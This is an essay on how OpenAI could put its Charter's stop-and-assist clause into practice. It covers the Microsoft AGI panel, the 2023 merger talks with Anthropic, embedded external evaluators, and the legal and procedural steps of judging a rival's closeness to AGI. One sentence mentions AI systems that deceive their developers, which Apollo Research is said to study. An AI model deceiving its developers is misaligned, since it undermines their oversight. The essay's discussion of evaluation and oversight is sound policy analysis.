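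In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue until 2032, even for models built after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members, define AGI or describe what evidence the panel would see.

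In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and did not mention the panel. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, described the phrase as an apparent reference to the clause. Greg Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract fits that reading. The arrangement with the panel had lasted six months, during which OpenAI had not declared AGI.

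This panel is the nearest precedent for the stop-and-assist clause, but it was built for a different incentive. OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI early, so the panel's job was to catch a false claim after OpenAI made one. Under the Charter, OpenAI would lose by declaring that a rival was close, so a panel that waited for that declaration would probably never start a review. Whoever judges rivals must therefore be able to open a review without OpenAI's permission.

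The Microsoft clause was also easier to apply, because it concerned OpenAI's own AGI, and the panel could presumably have examined OpenAI's systems with its cooperation. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and could have gone to court, whereas no rival has a contract with OpenAI to enforce. Even so, the companies replaced the AGI test with a date and a cap. They could do that because a date works in a payment schedule, but OpenAI can't know in advance when a competitor will come close to AGI.

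### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI's directors once considered putting a rival in charge of the company. On Friday 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid" with them, according to a company statement quoted in a law journal article by Fan and Nguyen. That weekend they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership.

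The fullest account of the merger talks with Anthropic is Sutskever's sworn testimony in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever, then an OpenAI director, joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. He recalled that they were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. He did not know what the obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute suggests they probably concerned both companies' complicated agreements with investors. Sutskever opposed the merger, but said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He confirmed in court in May 2026 that the talks took place.

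Toner publicly disputed Sutskever's account of her role. It is also unclear who made the first move. TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023) reported that the board had asked Amodei to take Altman's job and to consider a merger, and that he declined both. But Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

Closeness to AGI doesn't seem to have played any part in the merger talks with Anthropic. Sutskever did not mention it when a lawyer asked him about the merger. Toner explained in court that the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", as AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* relays from The Verge. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, which summarizes another press report, lists the difficulties. OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign, and Mira Murati,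 whom the board had counted on to steady the company, no longer wanted to be interim chief executive. The directors' dispute with Altman didn't concern a rival either. His temporary replacement, Emmett Shear, even denied that safety was the reason for the dismissal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*. OpenAI was also generally thought to be ahead of Anthropic at the time, so the Charter's condition would not have been met.

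The episode is still the best evidence of what might happen if OpenAI's board tried to stop competing with a rival. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and others into a new subsidiary. If the merger had gone ahead against the staff's wishes, much of OpenAI's talent might have moved to Microsoft, leaving as many serious developers as before. The directors were also trying to arrange in a weekend a merger that would normally take lawyers months. A board that expects to keep the Charter's promise has to work out the terms and prepare its staff long before the decision.

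### Embedded evaluators

The most promising source of evidence for a judge is independent evaluators working inside the developers, as Amodei proposed in his September 2026 essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the proposal. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic wants to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, and a judge would want the same.

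Six METR employees are to have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, except to user data, legal matters and the models' architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A judge doesn't need to know a model's architecture to find out what it can do. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, though it can ask METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance. That is a clear improvement on METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration, in which the company could redact anything not already public.

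OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but writes that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access that Altman promised. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs will be less frank with an assessor.

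Evaluators have tried to set standards. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred people, asks companies to use evaluators they don't own and have no other significant business with. Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, probably fails that test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. METR does not have that problem. It is also the only evaluator with agreements at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could measure them in the same way, which the words "before we do" require.

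The evaluators in these arrangements assess risk, not closeness to AGI, and the companies could end their access at any time because it is voluntary. But METR's work on Anthropic's acceleration already addresses part of the Charter's question, so adding the rest would be a fairly small extension if the companies agreed.

### Naming the judge, the event and the review dates

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Not For Private Gain's request to explain how it would put the stop-and-assist clause into practice. A useful answer would cover seven steps in order, and OpenAI could settle the first three without a rival's help.

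The first step is to name the judge. If OpenAI adopted the division of labour above, it would appoint an assessor for a fixed term, and the Foundation's board would have to respond to each estimate within a set time. A single body that both estimated and decided would be simpler and faster, but it would be either an insider with a stake in the answer or an outsider making a decision worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the arrangement failed, it would probably be because OpenAI picked a friendly assessor or dropped one after an unwelcome estimate. OpenAI could guard against this by agreeing not to dismiss an assessor without notifying the Attorneys General and giving reasons.

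OpenAI's lawyers may object to having a judge at all. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) discusses an abandoned plan for the two companies to test each other's models. It explains that a written warning from outside creates a record of known risk, and quotes Musk's view that a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. An assessor's letter putting Anthropic at 55% would be a similar record, and an Attorney General could use it in court. The lawyers' safest advice would therefore be never to commission the letter, which is a good reason for the Attorneys General to ask for one.

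Next OpenAI has to define the event that a rival must be close to, either by making the Charter's definition of AGI more precise or by choosing an earlier milestone such as fully automated AI research. In both cases, OpenAI will be tempted to change the definition when a rival gets close to meeting it. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their own AGI terms twice in six months. Publishing a dated definition would help, along with a rule that no change takes effect until after the next review.

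Scheduling reviews is the easiest step to get right. OpenAI and California's Attorney General are already supposed to set the agenda for their quarterly meetings in advance, so adding a standing item on rivals' closeness to AGI would take little effort. The assessor should also be able to call an extra review if, for example, a rival's log-perplexity starts to fall much faster. If the judge requires two estimates in a row above 50% to guard against a false alarm, the second should come within a month, because waiting for the next quarter would use up an eighth of the two-year window. Regular reviews tend to become a formality in which people copy their last answer into the new form. Asking each person for a fresh percentage makes that harder.

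### Getting access to a rival

Getting access to the rival's model is the hardest step, and OpenAI can't do it alone. According to Ehsan, who relies on a summary of earlier reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic's plan to test each other's models reached the contract stage before they dropped it for reasons nobody has explained. He lists some plausible obstacles. A tester would learn where a competitor's model is weak, which is normally a trade secret, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation).

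An intermediary avoids most of this if OpenAI never sees the evidence. The assessor could also ask for less by testing a single claim by the rival. Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that deceive their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators verify or refute specific claims by the company. Apollo has safety claims in mind, but the method would suit this question too. A rival could sign a claim such as "we don't expect any model we finish in the next 24 months to meet this definition", and the assessor would look for evidence against it. The assessor would need the rival's internal scores, training schedule and forecasts, but could tell OpenAI only whether the claim held up.

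A rival may still refuse to give the judge access, and its refusal would be weak evidence of whether it is close to AGI. If 80% of rivals close to AGI would refuse and 70% of the others would too, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, enough to raise a 40% estimate to 43%. The judge would then have to rely on public evidence, give a wider range and explain why. Refusal could also count against the rival as a "safety-conscious" project, since OpenAI can hardly help a company that won't show how it handles dangerous models. But OpenAI could then avoid having to help by demanding more access than any company would grant and counting the predictable refusal against the rival. The fair test is whether the rival gives the judge about as much access as it already gives its own evaluators.

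Competition law applies from the start of the inquiry, because competitors who exchange information about their plans and costs can break the law even if they never agree on anything. An intermediary that releases only a conclusion lowers that risk, and companies planning a merger already use separate outside teams in a similar way. The rival's lawyers will still want written assurances, and getting them takes time that the judge may not have.

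### Announcing the verdict and negotiating the terms

Once the assessor has an estimate, OpenAI has to decide how much to publish. A bare "yes" or "no" protects the rival's secrets best but doesn't show whether the decision was close. A short statement would be enough. For example, OpenAI could state that the trigger has not been met, that the estimate is between 40% and 55%, and that the assessor had no access to internal models. The full reasoning could go to the Attorneys General in confidence.

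If a judge announced that Anthropic was probably within two years of AGI, Anthropic's share price would jump and other developers might rush to catch up, worsening the race the clause was meant to calm. Staying silent until there is a "yes" wouldn't help, because investors would watch for any sign of one. Publishing in the same format on fixed dates would make each announcement less dramatic, though a "yes" would still attract attention.

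Disagreement also needs recording, because the rule for combining opinions can decide the answer. Suppose five assessors estimate the rival's chance at 35%, 40%, 45%, 55% and 80%. The median is 45% and a vote goes three to two against, but the average is 51%, which meets the Charter's example of a better-than-even chance. OpenAI would need to choose the rule before anyone gives a number. AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company staff's. Not For Private Gain asks the Attorneys General to require OpenAI to document the Safety and Security Committee's important decisions as the committee makes them. A dissenter who expects to be proved right in eighteen months has more reason to speak up if there is a dated record. The main danger is that people soften their estimates to avoid being the only one who disagrees,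 so each assessor should write down a figure before the group meets.

The last step is to negotiate the assistance. If the deal combined the two companies, the Foundation would have to approve any sale of the corporation's material assets and give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. Large mergers in the United States also need clearance from the competition authorities, and an investigation can take many months.

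Competition law is a problem even without a merger. A company can choose on its own to leave a market, but an agreement with a competitor to stop competing is close to the textbook example of an illegal deal. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding among its members to protect public safety. OpenAI could reduce the risk by stopping on its own initiative and by publishing its safety research instead of giving it to one company. It could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement, but only a new law would remove the risk altogether.

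This suggests that OpenAI should stop first and negotiate afterwards. It could pause new training runs for, say, 90 days while the lawyers work, since it needs nobody's consent to pause and can easily reverse the decision. Without a deadline, talks could go on until the rival had built AGI. If the rival turned down the help, as Amodei reportedly turned down the board in 2023, the Foundation would then have to choose between staying stopped and starting again, and explain its choice.

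### Whether a company would ever find its own trigger met

The strongest objection to the procedure is that no company would ever conclude that its promise to stop had come into force. Everyone with the power to decide at OpenAI owns shares, answers to people who do, or sits on the board of a foundation that holds a quarter of the company. At each step they could plausibly argue that it was too early to stop because the definition is unclear, the evidence is incomplete, the rival isn't careful enough, or other competitors would carry on regardless. Each of these might be true, so the company could fail to stop without anyone acting in bad faith.

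The best reply to doubts that a company would find its own trigger met is that Anthropic did something similar in November 2026, when it announced that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration even though this would bring extra obligations. By then METR had published its estimate, and misleading investors in the coming share sale could have had legal consequences. This suggests that a company can find its own trigger met when an outsider has published an estimate and a false denial would carry legal risk.

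However, Anthropic's threshold required it only to take more precautions, so this single precedent is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up its business, as the Charter's threshold would require. An outside assessor could realistically make OpenAI answer the question in public. If an assessor put a rival's chance of success above 50% and the Foundation still decided to compete, it would have to give its reasons to two Attorneys General and to its own staff, some of whom joined because of the Charter.

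OpenAI is also more likely to accept such an arrangement early, while it doesn't know whether it will be the leader or the company that has to stop and assist. If Anthropic and Google made the same promise under the same assessor, each company would agree to stop competing if it fell behind, in return for help if it led.
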